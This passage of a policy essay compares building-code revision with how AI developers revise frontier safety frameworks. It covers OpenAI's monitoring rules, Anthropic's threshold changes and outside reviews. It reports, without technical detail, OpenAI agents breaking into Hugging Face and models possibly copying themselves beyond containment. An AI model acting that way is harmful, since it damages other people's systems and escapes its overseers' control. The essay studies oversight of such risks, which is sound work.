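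The thresholds in OpenAI's rule should also be treated with the suspicion Ridley had for the figure of 5 pounds per square inch. GPT-5.6 Sol happened to be one of the models involved in July, but a weaker model with access to other agents' discoveries might be just as dangerous. The 30 minutes allowed for clearing an alert is a guess. OpenAI should mark these thresholds as provisional and set a date for replacing them.

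### When the harm may be irreversible

The formula for updating an estimate doesn't help if the first failure is permanent, because the developer must act on weak evidence from before the failure or not at all. This is the best reason to be stricter with AI than a simple comparison of losses would suggest. An unnecessary pause delays a run by weeks, and the developer can then restart it.

Collman and colleagues would go further by having developers estimate the total risk they impose on society, including from dangers nobody has thought of, and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. None of the five frameworks they reviewed stated how much remaining risk the company would accept. Without that figure, neither a company nor its critics can show whether a revision went far enough or too far.

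A large enough imagined harm justifies any rule, whatever it costs and however little it does. Multiplying $200 billion by a made-up probability gives a made-up result. A rule's supporters should at least be able to describe how the failure would happen and which step the rule would interrupt. They can do so in detail for the Hugging Face intrusion. The steps leading to loss of control over a much more capable model are more speculative, although several of the early ones occurred in July.

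One sensible approach is to set stricter rules for actions a company can't undo. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies. Giving an untested model access to the internet is nearly irreversible, because the model may copy itself or damage other people's systems. Strict rules make sense for both actions even when the evidence is thin. A developer can stop a training run in a well-sealed environment at any time, so it can start with lighter rules there and tighten them as it learns more.

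Strict rules also cost a company less if it has prepared for delays. A developer that needs every training run to finish on schedule will find any safety rule expensive. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training. Collman and colleagues found that the company had dropped this commitment by March 2025.

### Work that moves and incidents that stay hidden

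Heavy rules may push work towards developers who don't follow them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) predicted that the cost of monitoring would reduce profits and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. Other countries also have capable models. Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) noted that a Chinese open-source model helped with the defence when an American company's models attacked another American company. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

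This argument has some force against rules on what customers may do with a model, but much less against rules on containment. If OpenAI refuses a request that a freely available model will answer, it prevents little harm and loses a customer, who may be a defender. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's own computers, and a better sandbox would have prevented that attack regardless of what anyone in China was doing. The eWeek prediction also matters less for small companies than it seems, because OpenAI's monitoring rule applies only to very capable models.

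The effect on disclosure is harder to judge. Four days after OpenAI admitted its role, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had asked the company for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences and for full details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A victim is entitled to ask for that, but other developers could conclude that admitting an incident is expensive. OpenAI published 19 more cases by mid-October, which suggests that the pressure did not stop it from disclosing incidents. But outsiders had exposed the German wiki by then, and the number of incidents that other companies have kept private is unknown.

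If a company knows that every near miss it reports will bring a permanent new restriction on that company alone, it has a reason to stop looking for them. A government or an industry group can reduce that incentive by applying the resulting rule to everyone who does the same kind of work, including those who reported nothing. The penalty for hiding an incident should also be larger than the cost of complying with the rule it would have prompted. If compliance costs $10 million a year and the chance of being caught is one in five, the fine would have to exceed $50 million for each year of concealment to make hiding more expensive, on average, than complying.

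## Who writes and approves the revision

Most of the experts who can judge a proposed rule work for firms that the rule would bind. Political scientists call it capture when those firms steer a rule-making body in their own interest. Firms have influenced building codes by packing votes, securing committee seats, controlling test results, funding the bodies that write the rules and run the tests, and lobbying the legislatures that adopt the codes.

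### Packing a vote

In 1980 almost all electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, was made of steel. A manufacturer of plastic conduit proposed that the NFPA's National Electrical Code allow its product, and one of the NFPA's expert panels agreed. Final approval required a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, worked with others in the industry to recruit 230 people to join the NFPA and vote no. Together they spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. Allied alone brought 155, including staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. None of the recruits spoke in the debate. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's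 *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988). Without the 230 recruits, it would have passed by 390 to 164.

The plastic manufacturer appealed to the NFPA's board, which decided that the steel makers had got around its rules but had not broken them. The manufacturer also asked for a Tentative Interim Amendment, which the NFPA refused because the matter wasn't urgent enough. The 1984 code allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys, and the 1987 code allowed it in all buildings. The packed vote therefore delayed the change by one edition for buildings under three storeys and by two for taller ones.

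The manufacturer sued under antitrust law. A jury found that Allied had subverted the NFPA's process and awarded $3.8 million, which the law triples. Allied argued that because states routinely copy the code into law, lobbying the NFPA was like lobbying a legislature, which antitrust law protects even when the campaign is deceptive. Its counsel also told the U.S. Supreme Court that the NFPA openly allowed interested members to choose representatives and instruct them how to vote.

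The Court ruled seven to two against Allied. It held that a firm with money at stake loses that protection when it uses decision-making power inside a private standards body whose members compete in the market. Following the body's rules was no defence, because the rules might not guard against bias.

But the jury also found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, and there was some scientific reason to worry that it would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The outcome of the 1980 meeting depended on how many people the steel makers could bring, not on whether that worry was justified. A rule-making body has to judge objections on their merits, because a firm with a selfish reason to object may still be right.

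### Committee seats and state legislatures

An industry can gain influence through guaranteed committee seats, without packing a meeting. In October 2019 The New York Times reported that the International Code Council (ICC) had an undisclosed written agreement with the National Association of Home Builders. It guaranteed the builders four of the 11 voting seats on two committees that consider changes to the codes for houses. According to the newspaper, this helped the builders block changes that would have made new houses more energy-efficient or better able to withstand floods and storms.

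The builders hold four of a committee's 11 votes, and a proposal needs six to win the committee's support. If the builders all vote against a proposal, its supporters must win six of the other seven votes. If the committee rejects the proposal, the officials who cast the final vote can approve it only with a two-thirds majority.

The builders still lost a vote in September 2008, when the ICC's governmental members voted 1,283 to 470 to require sprinklers in new houses from 2011. NIST economists had estimated in 2007 that the sprinklers would be worth more than they cost. The builders countered that smoke alarms provided most of the protection at a fraction of the price, and took their case to the states.

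Only California and Maryland went on to require sprinklers in new houses statewide. About half the states passed laws barring officials from imposing the requirement. Pennsylvania's requirement took effect in January 2011, and the legislature repealed it within four months. The repeal law also introduced the two-thirds rule that kept the state on its 2009 codes for years.

Not all of this is capture. Legislators are entitled to decide that a safety measure costs too much, and they do so in public, where voters can object. The Supreme Court similarly treated lobbying a government differently from packing a private meeting. But supporters of sprinklers had to win at every stage and then again in each state, so the builders needed to win at only one stage.

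### Control of test results

Influence over test results is harder for outsiders to notice than a vote or a repeal. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation. Arconic made the panels, and its tests from the mid-2000s showed that they burned far worse when folded into box-shaped "cassettes" than when riveted flat. Cassettes were later used at Grenfell. The Inquiry found that Arconic deliberately concealed the danger from the market. Arconic denied misleading anyone.

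Celotex made most of the tower's insulation. In early 2014 a wall containing it failed a large-scale fire test at BRE, the testing laboratory that had been part of the government until 1997. In May Celotex repeated the test with fire-resisting boards at critical points in the wall, and the wall passed. BRE's report on the test did not mention the boards. The Inquiry found that BRE had been complicit. It also found that a third company, Kingspan, had for years sold insulation for tall buildings on the basis of a test that did not justify such general use.

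The government's guidance accepted this kind of large-scale test as a way to show that a wall was safe. A manufacturer could therefore defeat the rule without changing its wording. Balanced committees would not have helped, because their members would have read the same misleading reports.

BRE's income was part of the problem, because after privatisation it depended on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested. The Inquiry concluded that BRE had put keeping its customers ahead of the integrity of its work. The evidence that industry money influences bodies that write codes is weaker. Places Journal's *Double Vision* describes industry advertisements on the hotel key cards at the ICC's annual conference, where the gas and concrete associations received special recognition as donors. Such support could help a sponsor get a hearing, but these examples don't show that it changed anyone's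 vote.

### The industry's reply and two remedies

Industries reply that they have the expertise and pay the costs. Places Journal, though critical of their influence, concedes that most of the people best equipped to write a code will come from the trades it regulates. The NFPA grew out of an 1895 meeting in Boston between five insurance company representatives and the head of a firm that made sprinklers. They wanted to limit insurance losses and sell sprinklers, and the NFPA went on to require devices that have made fires much less deadly. Commercial interest can therefore strengthen or weaken a rule, and firms that sell safety equipment also lobby.

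One remedy is to balance the committees. The NFPA allows no single interest more than a third of the votes on a technical committee. This protects the drafting stage, and in 1980 the expert panel did support plastic conduit. But Allied was still able to defeat the proposal, because the members who attended the annual meeting made the final decision.

The ICC's remedy is to leave the final vote to government officials, who have less to gain from any particular product. That would have kept Allied's recruits out. But in late 2019 unusually large numbers of local officials voted for a more demanding energy code, and home builders and the gas industry objected that many of these officials had little experience of the process. In March 2021 the ICC's board moved the energy code to a committee process with no final vote by officials. The ICC argued that a committee could study the questions more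 deeply, which may be true, but it made the change after the builders had again lost a vote of officials.

If the procedure for changing a remedy is weak, the remedy can easily be undone. An AI developer can usually change both its safety rules and the procedure for revising them.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Frontier AI developers write their own safety frameworks. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the people who write and approve a revision are independent of those who gain from a looser rule than to ask whether industry has captured the rule-maker.

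Most companies' published frameworks give outsiders little help in working out who writes and approves a revision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study from the nonprofit SaferAI. The criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its own decisions. For each company on each criterion, the researchers published a score, quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

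Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 companies would score 54%, so most could improve greatly by copying their competitors. The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best practices reached 75%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero.

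The percentages mean less than the comparisons. SaferAI scored the companies using a scheme its own researchers developed, and someone else might weight the criteria differently. The scores reflect written commitments, so a careful company with a short document would do badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They conclude that the frameworks currently work better as internal tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

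The study also found that some commitments appeared to have weakened or become less specific over time, without clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a sensible adjustment or a retreat from a commitment without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

Anthropic's first major revision, in October 2024, shows how hard the distinction can be to draw even when a company explains its changes. The original policy called for a sixfold safety margin between the models Anthropic had tested and the point where stronger safeguards would be needed. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin. The new version replaced the figure with a more general requirement, which Anthropic justified by saying that the science of testing could not yet support a precise one. The explanation is plausible,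 and Anthropic disclosed the failure voluntarily. But the company had missed a target and then removed it, and nobody outside could check whether a better test was possible.

### OpenAI's exception for rivals' releases

OpenAI set four conditions for adjusting its requirements after a rival's high-risk release. It must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

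These conditions are much better than an unwritten exception. The public acknowledgement is especially useful, because it gives critics something to respond to.

But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to satisfy as more companies loosen their rules. Suppose four companies loosen their safeguards in turn, and each adds 5% to the existing risk and calls the increase too small to matter. Together they raise the total risk by about 22% (1.05<sup>4</sup> ≈ 1.22). Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

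Competition may justify looser limits on what customers can do with a model, but not looser containment. OpenAI's revision should therefore limit the clause to safeguards against customer misuse. It should also make any adjustment temporary, require an outside body to confirm what the rival did, and set a date by which the old requirement returns unless OpenAI justifies keeping the change.

Anthropic had a similar exception, which grew with each major version. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections.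 The third reversed the default, so Anthropic now commits itself to a lower level of future safeguards and will go higher only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

### Who assesses the risk at OpenAI

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, is partly about wording. OpenAI says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for such areas. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that nobody disputes that arrangement. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to work on self-improving AI systems.

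Spreading the work across teams has some advantages, because people close to a model notice things that a central team would miss, and a central team can end up recording warnings without acting on them. But people in a product team may feel pressure not to report a serious risk if doing so would delay a colleague's launch. The common reporting line to Jain could offset that pressure if Jain can stop a release, or at least take an objection to the board. These leaders' authority matters more than whether a team called Preparedness still exists, but OpenAI has not publicly explained how much they have.

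### Anthropic's changes to its thresholds

Anthropic publishes more about its revisions than most developers, so outsiders can examine them more closely. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that language and the promise to pause that it implied.

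Anthropic explained this as a collective action problem. If careful companies paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also thought the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. The new version added a public list of safety goals and requires Anthropic to explain in its regular Risk Reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

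Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to prefer a candid policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They still worry that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI was harsher about both the rewrite and Anthropic's separate legal compliance document, which Calvin said had no binding provisions on models used internally. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both as necessary for flexibility.

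The changes to individual thresholds received less attention, but their timing is awkward.

| Change | Reason Anthropic gave | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025: sophisticated insiders removed from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard must withstand | The dangers at this level mostly don't depend on an insider stealing the model | Eight days before Anthropic first applied the standard |
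| 24 February 2026: threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work replaced by a higher one | Part of a complete rewrite | Fourteen days after Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the old one |
| 8 July 2026: research threshold no longer met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes | The threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement | Seven days before the date on which the next Risk Report assessed its models |

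The February change also affected what Anthropic had to do. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but wrote that such judgements were becoming more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one, at which a "strong argument" for safety became a recommendation to the whole industry.

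The July change is easier to defend. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI, but AI keeps it at its usual speed. AI has then doubled the pace from what it would have been, but the threshold is not crossed because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that this would not be the runaway acceleration the threshold is meant to detect, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. The argument is logical, but it means AI might take over most of the research without the threshold being crossed, and that shift would itself be a reason for closer oversight.

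Crossing this threshold is also one of the conditions that require Anthropic to get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. Raising the threshold therefore narrows the circumstances in which outsiders must check Anthropic's work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. It had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, but Anthropic arranged outside reviews anyway.

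One of them, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), addressed the research threshold. METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The revised policy can still have consequences. Later in November, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy.

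This doesn't prove that Anthropic moved a threshold to avoid it. A company often discovers that a definition is faulty only when it tries to apply it to a real model, so honest corrections will also tend to come just before decisions. Outsiders can't tell from the dates which motive a company had. In May 2026 Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, saying the new wording better matched the threat it had in mind. Mowshowitz objected that the threshold now covers only models that can replace scarce human experts, although there may be other routes to such a weapon.

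Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never write strict ones, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so when a decision is pending, even if that means following a rule they now consider mistaken. That seems right, since companies adopt thresholds in advance because they expect to find reasons to go ahead once a model is finished.

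### Industry's share of European AI standards

Companies hold many of the seats on outside committees that write AI rules. The European Union asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for its AI Act, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and fewer than one in ten came from civil society.

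That share is far above the NFPA's limit of one third for any single interest, but the comparison is rough. A software company and a hospital supplier that buys its software may want opposite things, and the NFPA would count them separately. The figure measures participation rather than influence over the final wording, and national standards bodies cast the formal votes. The standards also mainly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than frontier safety frameworks.

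A government that turned frameworks into detailed standards would probably face the same imbalance. Drafting takes years of unpaid meetings, and a large company can spare an engineer more easily than a charity can. Paying independent experts to attend would help more than just inviting them.

### Safeguards for a revision

A company that revises its framework should publish a comparison of the old text with the new. Anthropic posts marked-up copies for most of its smaller updates, but its public log lists none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two largest rewrites. Since a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, the company should instead list every old commitment and say whether it kept, changed or dropped it, and where the new wording is. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* already does something similar for the company's safety goals. It keeps each goal's original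 wording and target date after the company completes or substantially changes the goal.

Each change that loosens a rule needs its own stated reason. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to record what changed, but not why. The company does explain its changes, in the policy's changelog and in posts such as its announcement of version 3.0. But an explanation of a whole rewrite can omit the reason for changing a single threshold. A useful changelog entry would give the old rule, the evidence against it, the safeguard that replaces it and any model that would be treated differently because of the change.

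Companies should also adopt a rule that a looser threshold doesn't apply to models they are already testing. Anthropic would then have judged its July models by the wording in force when testing began, and could have used the new definition for later ones. This rule would sometimes force a company to meet a requirement that it has good reason to abandon, but only for one generation of models. The company would no longer gain anything by loosening a rule at the last minute. Corrections that make a rule stricter could apply immediately.

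Outside reviewers should examine the draft framework as well as the reports written under it. The main outside review process in Anthropic's policy covers only the reports, but its standards for choosing reviewers are good. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

The terms of a review matter as much as who carries it out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers can be confident of this only because METR published the terms. A company could still use a veto to suppress the review that matters most. Companies should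 be able to remove secrets from a review but not to block it.

Named reviewers can make a difference. Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) published both versions in May, with an appendix explaining how they differed.

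The company should also record internal disagreement. On an NFPA committee, a member who votes no must give a reason, and the other members see it before the ballot closes. Anthropic sends internal feedback on its Risk Reports to the board and the Trust, but its policy has no similar step for changes to the policy. A developer could publish the number of senior safety staff who objected to loosening the framework, with a summary of their reasons and no names. The summary would show whether the people who know the models best thought the change was safe. Some people will keep quiet if they expect publication, so staff also need a private way to reach the board.

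The need for expertise is no longer a good reason to keep the revision process entirely inside the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports having outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators would know enough to challenge a technical excuse for weakening a rule. They should see a draft revision before the board does, and the board should have to answer their objections in writing.

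The board should then approve the revision, as Anthropic already requires. There, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the directors consult the Trust. Directors have their own reasons to favour a release, particularly when a company is preparing to sell shares, so their approval is a weak check if they see only management's summary. They also need to consider more than whether the procedure was followed. The NFPA's board let the 1980 vote stand because the steel makers had followed the rules. Anthropic's annual outside compliance review is similarly limited, because it covers whether the company followed its main procedures but not the results. The reviewers should also have to say whether each revision weakened the safeguards.

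## Applying new rules to existing models

When a board approves a stricter framework, it has to decide whether the new rules cover models already on sale, models that only the company's staff use, and partly finished training runs. Grandfathering exempts them from the new rules, and retrofitting upgrades them to comply.

### Why most building rules spare old buildings

Athanasiou explains in *Too little, too late?* (2021) that North American buildings generally have to meet only the codes in force when they were designed and built. Adding a staircase to a drawing is fairly cheap, but adding one to a finished block may mean taking rooms from residents. Owners can also reasonably say that they followed the rules at the time.

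But a rule that applies only to new buildings works very slowly. If a city replaces 1% of its buildings each year, 74% of today's buildings will still be standing in 30 years (0.99<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.74). These buildings often have the flaw that prompted the rule. The Station nightclub, for example, was an existing building that needed no sprinklers under the 2003 model codes.

### A lower standard for existing buildings

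The NFPA's Life Safety Code deals with this by giving most types of building two chapters, one for new buildings and one for existing ones. A new hospital corridor must be at least 8 feet wide and an existing one at least 4 feet, according to an explanation of the code from the City of Auburn, Maine (2015). The NFPA can raise the minimum for existing buildings in each new edition.

LeadingAge's *Using the LSC Grandfathering Myths* (2023) warns providers of care to older people not to rely on a building's age. Any provider in Medicare or Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, must comply with the 2012 edition of the Life Safety Code, whenever its building went up. But the code makes some allowance for age. Under a clause quoted in the Florida Building Commission's *2012 NFPA 101 changes compared to 2012 IBC*, existing buildings that don't meet the other standards the code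 refers to may stay in service unless the local official finds a "serious hazard". The official can also relax a requirement for an existing building if full compliance would be impractical and the building is clearly reasonably safe without it.

Fire codes also apply to old buildings by regulating what people do in them. NFSA's *Application of the Fire Code to Existing Buildings*, from the fire sprinkler industry's association, gives spray-finishing rooms as an example. Someone who sprays flammable paint in a workshop may need sprinklers there, however old the building is. This approach suits AI well because the danger often depends more on what a model is doing than on when the company trained it.

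### Los Angeles's earthquake order

In 2015 Los Angeles ordered owners to strengthen two kinds of older buildings against earthquakes. The first is the "soft-story" wooden apartment block, whose ground floor is weak because much of it is open parking. One such block collapsed in the 1994 Northridge earthquake, killing 16 people. The second is the "non-ductile" concrete building, which has too little steel to bend without breaking.

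The city did not wait for another earthquake. The ordinance followed a report that Mayor Eric Garcetti and the seismologist Lucy Jones had produced nearly a year earlier, according to the National Law Review. An owner's time limit started only when an order arrived, and the city sent the orders in stages. For wooden blocks, it started with those that had at least three storeys and 16 homes, as LADBS's *Soft Story Retrofit Program* sets out. (LADBS is the city's building department.)

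The table combines LADBS's *Soft Story Retrofit Program Status* (2024) with its *Non-Ductile Concrete Retrofit Program Status* (2024).

| Building type | Number | Deadlines, counted from the order | Share that had done each step by February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden soft-story | 12,347 | Plans in 2 years, permit in 3½, work finished in 7 | 95%, 89%, 76% |
| Non-ductile concrete | 1,194 | Checklist in 3 years, plans in 10, work finished in 25 | 62%, 12%, 6% |

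Los Angeles's wooden buildings show that a retrofit order can work. In March 2019, 14% complied with the city's retrofit law, according to KFI AM 640's *14% of Soft-Story Structures Compliant With 2015 L.A. Seismic Retrofit Law* (2019), and the share passed three-quarters within five years. Some of the 2,970 unfinished buildings may not have been late, because their owners could have received later orders. The number of finished buildings may also have been higher than recorded, because the city listed some strengthened buildings as unfinished. In the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles’ building earthquake retrofit data have been outdated for years* (2024), owners said they had lost tenants because of these errors.

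Concrete buildings have much longer partly because the work is harder. But the ordinance covers concrete buildings with permits from before January 1977, so an owner who received an order in 2018 would have until 2043 to fix a weakness that the city stopped allowing in new buildings 66 years earlier. If the chance of an earthquake strong enough to bring such a building down is 1% a year, the chance of at least one is about 7% over seven years and 22% over 25.

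Even the city had trouble following its own rule. In 2019 its building department identified 21 city-owned buildings that might be non-ductile. The city invited consultants to assess them, but none replied, so its own engineers did it, according to the Los Angeles City Administrative Officer. By 2023 the engineers had completed the checklists, which owners have three years to submit.

### England's cladding repairs

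England's repair programme is much larger. At the end of July 2026, the government was tracking 4,697 residential buildings at least 11 metres tall with unsafe cladding, according to *Building Safety Remediation* (2026) from the housing ministry, MHCLG. Nine years after the Grenfell fire, work had not started on 46% of them, which contained about 104,000 homes.

| Group of buildings | Total | Finished | Under way | Not started |
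|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 18 metres, with panels of the Grenfell type | 516 | 478 | 24 | 14 |
| Over 18 metres, other cladding (Building Safety Fund) | 639 | 487 | 75 | 77 |
| Over 11 metres (Cladding Safety Scheme) | 1,438 | 127 | 269 | 1,042 |
| All tracked buildings, including other programmes | 4,697 | 1,833 | 718 | 2,146 |

Work on the most dangerous buildings is nearly finished because the government dealt with them first. The Cladding Safety Scheme opened fully only in July 2023, which explains some of its poor record. *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) described the growth in the tracked total since January as a growing backlog, but the total includes finished buildings. In July, most of the increase came from social landlords supplying missing records, and most of the buildings they added were already finished.

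The government hasn't yet identified all the unsafe buildings, and it expects its programmes to cover between 1,100 and 2,600 more than it has confirmed. It also moved away from using height alone to decide who gets help by extending funding in July to buildings below 11 metres, ranked by risk, as Loc reported in *Cladding funding extended to low-rise buildings* (2026). Campaigners worried that the money would not be enough to avoid further delays.

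In March 2025, MHCLG estimated the total cost at between £11.8 billion and £22.7 billion. It expected public programmes to pay 56% to 67% of this, and developers, social landlords and others to pay the rest. The government wants to recover £3.4 billion of its share through a levy on new development, so people who build or buy new homes will help pay for repairs to unsafe older ones.

In the meantime, some residents have depended on a "waking watch", in which guards patrol the building to raise the alarm if a fire starts. The government has set up funds to replace these patrols with alarm systems, which leave the cladding in place but give people more time to get out. By November 2026 ministers had also brought a bill to speed up the repairs, and it was in committee. *Will the government’s new remediation bill actually work?* (Apps, 2026) reports on MPs questioning witnesses there.

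### Which models to upgrade

AI developers have an easier job than the owners of these buildings. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter for every user at once. It also replaces its models often, so it can't justify exempting an old one from new rules on the grounds that it was built to last for decades.

A stricter rule should therefore apply by default to every model the company still controls, which is the reverse of the default in most building codes. Any exemption should need a written reason. The NFPA's conditions for relaxing a rule would work here too. The person granting the exemption would have to show that the model is reasonably safe without the change and that full compliance is impractical. That person should not belong to the team that wants to keep using the model.

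Some exemptions will be justified. If training gave a model an unwanted behaviour, removing it takes more training, which can change other behaviour that customers depend on. Instead of retraining, a framework could accept tighter access limits and closer monitoring until the model is replaced, much as the Life Safety Code accepts narrower corridors in existing buildings. The exemption should end on a fixed date, because a company could otherwise keep an old model in use indefinitely under the weaker standard.

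Developers can also avoid much of England's argument over who pays. OpenAI says it won't charge customers for its new monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That seems right for a defect the company created. But bearing the cost gives the company a reason to define the upgrade narrowly, so the framework should set the scope, not the finance team.

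### Models on sale through a developer's servers

The developer keeps the weights of these models, so a revised framework can require almost anything except undoing what a model has already done. For example, it can require the developer to add new filters, restrict some abilities to approved users, monitor accounts or withdraw the model.

Companies can also apply different safeguards to different users. OpenAI released Astra widely but limited its strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Fried reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI says it also trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more requests from users flagged as possibly high-risk. Controls like these let a company respond to a new danger within days without taking the model away from everyone.

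A reasonable rule would give the company a week to restrict a newly discovered dangerous ability and 30 days to install a lasting safeguard. If the company missed the second deadline, the restriction would stay in place. Customers who lose a feature at short notice could fairly complain, but switching to another model is usually much easier than leaving a flat that can't be sold.

Anthropic took a narrower step on 30 November 2026. It announced a pause on the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause does not by itself affect models already on sale. If the current filters are too weak for the next model, Anthropic should explain why they are good enough for the present ones. The reason may be that the present models are less dangerous,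 but readers would need to see the evidence.

### Models used only inside the company

A company can restrict an internal model without breaking any customer's product, but outsiders have a harder time telling whether it has done so.

When OpenAI restarted work after the Hugging Face intrusion, it applied its new rules to existing work. It checked each workload, such as a training run or a set of tests, before letting it resume, even if the workload had started under the old rules.

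OpenAI also set requirements according to risk, applying its strictest security to all work involving Astra or specialised cyber models and to any other cyber-related work. Its monitoring rule covered existing models from the first day, because it starts at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", which makes it more credible that the checks were real.

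Los Angeles reports progress better than OpenAI, publishing how many buildings have met each deadline. In August, OpenAI said only that a "significant number" of Astra workloads remained paused. It could have published monthly counts of workloads cleared, changed and still waiting without revealing any secrets.

Anthropic is trying a lighter rule for new internal models. According to Amodei, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more capable. This gives staff time to find problems before the model helps to build its successor. But Anthropic has sometimes taken much longer than two weeks to find problems. It didn't discover its January 2026 break-in until August. The wait will therefore be most useful if staff have tests ready to run on the first day and somebody can extend it.

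A revised framework should also cover models that a company has deactivated. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the July attack, but the weights still exist. Anyone who uses such a model again, even for an investigation, should have to follow the rules in force at that time.

### Training runs under way

Developers can stop a training run partway through, save a copy and continue later, and the main drawback is delay. A new framework can therefore require every unfinished run to meet the new security and monitoring standards by its next saved copy, or to pause until it can.

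Exempting training runs already under way would also encourage companies to start new runs early. Property developers in England rushed to submit applications before a levy took effect, and an AI company that knew a stricter rule was coming would have a similar reason to start its largest run before the rule applied.

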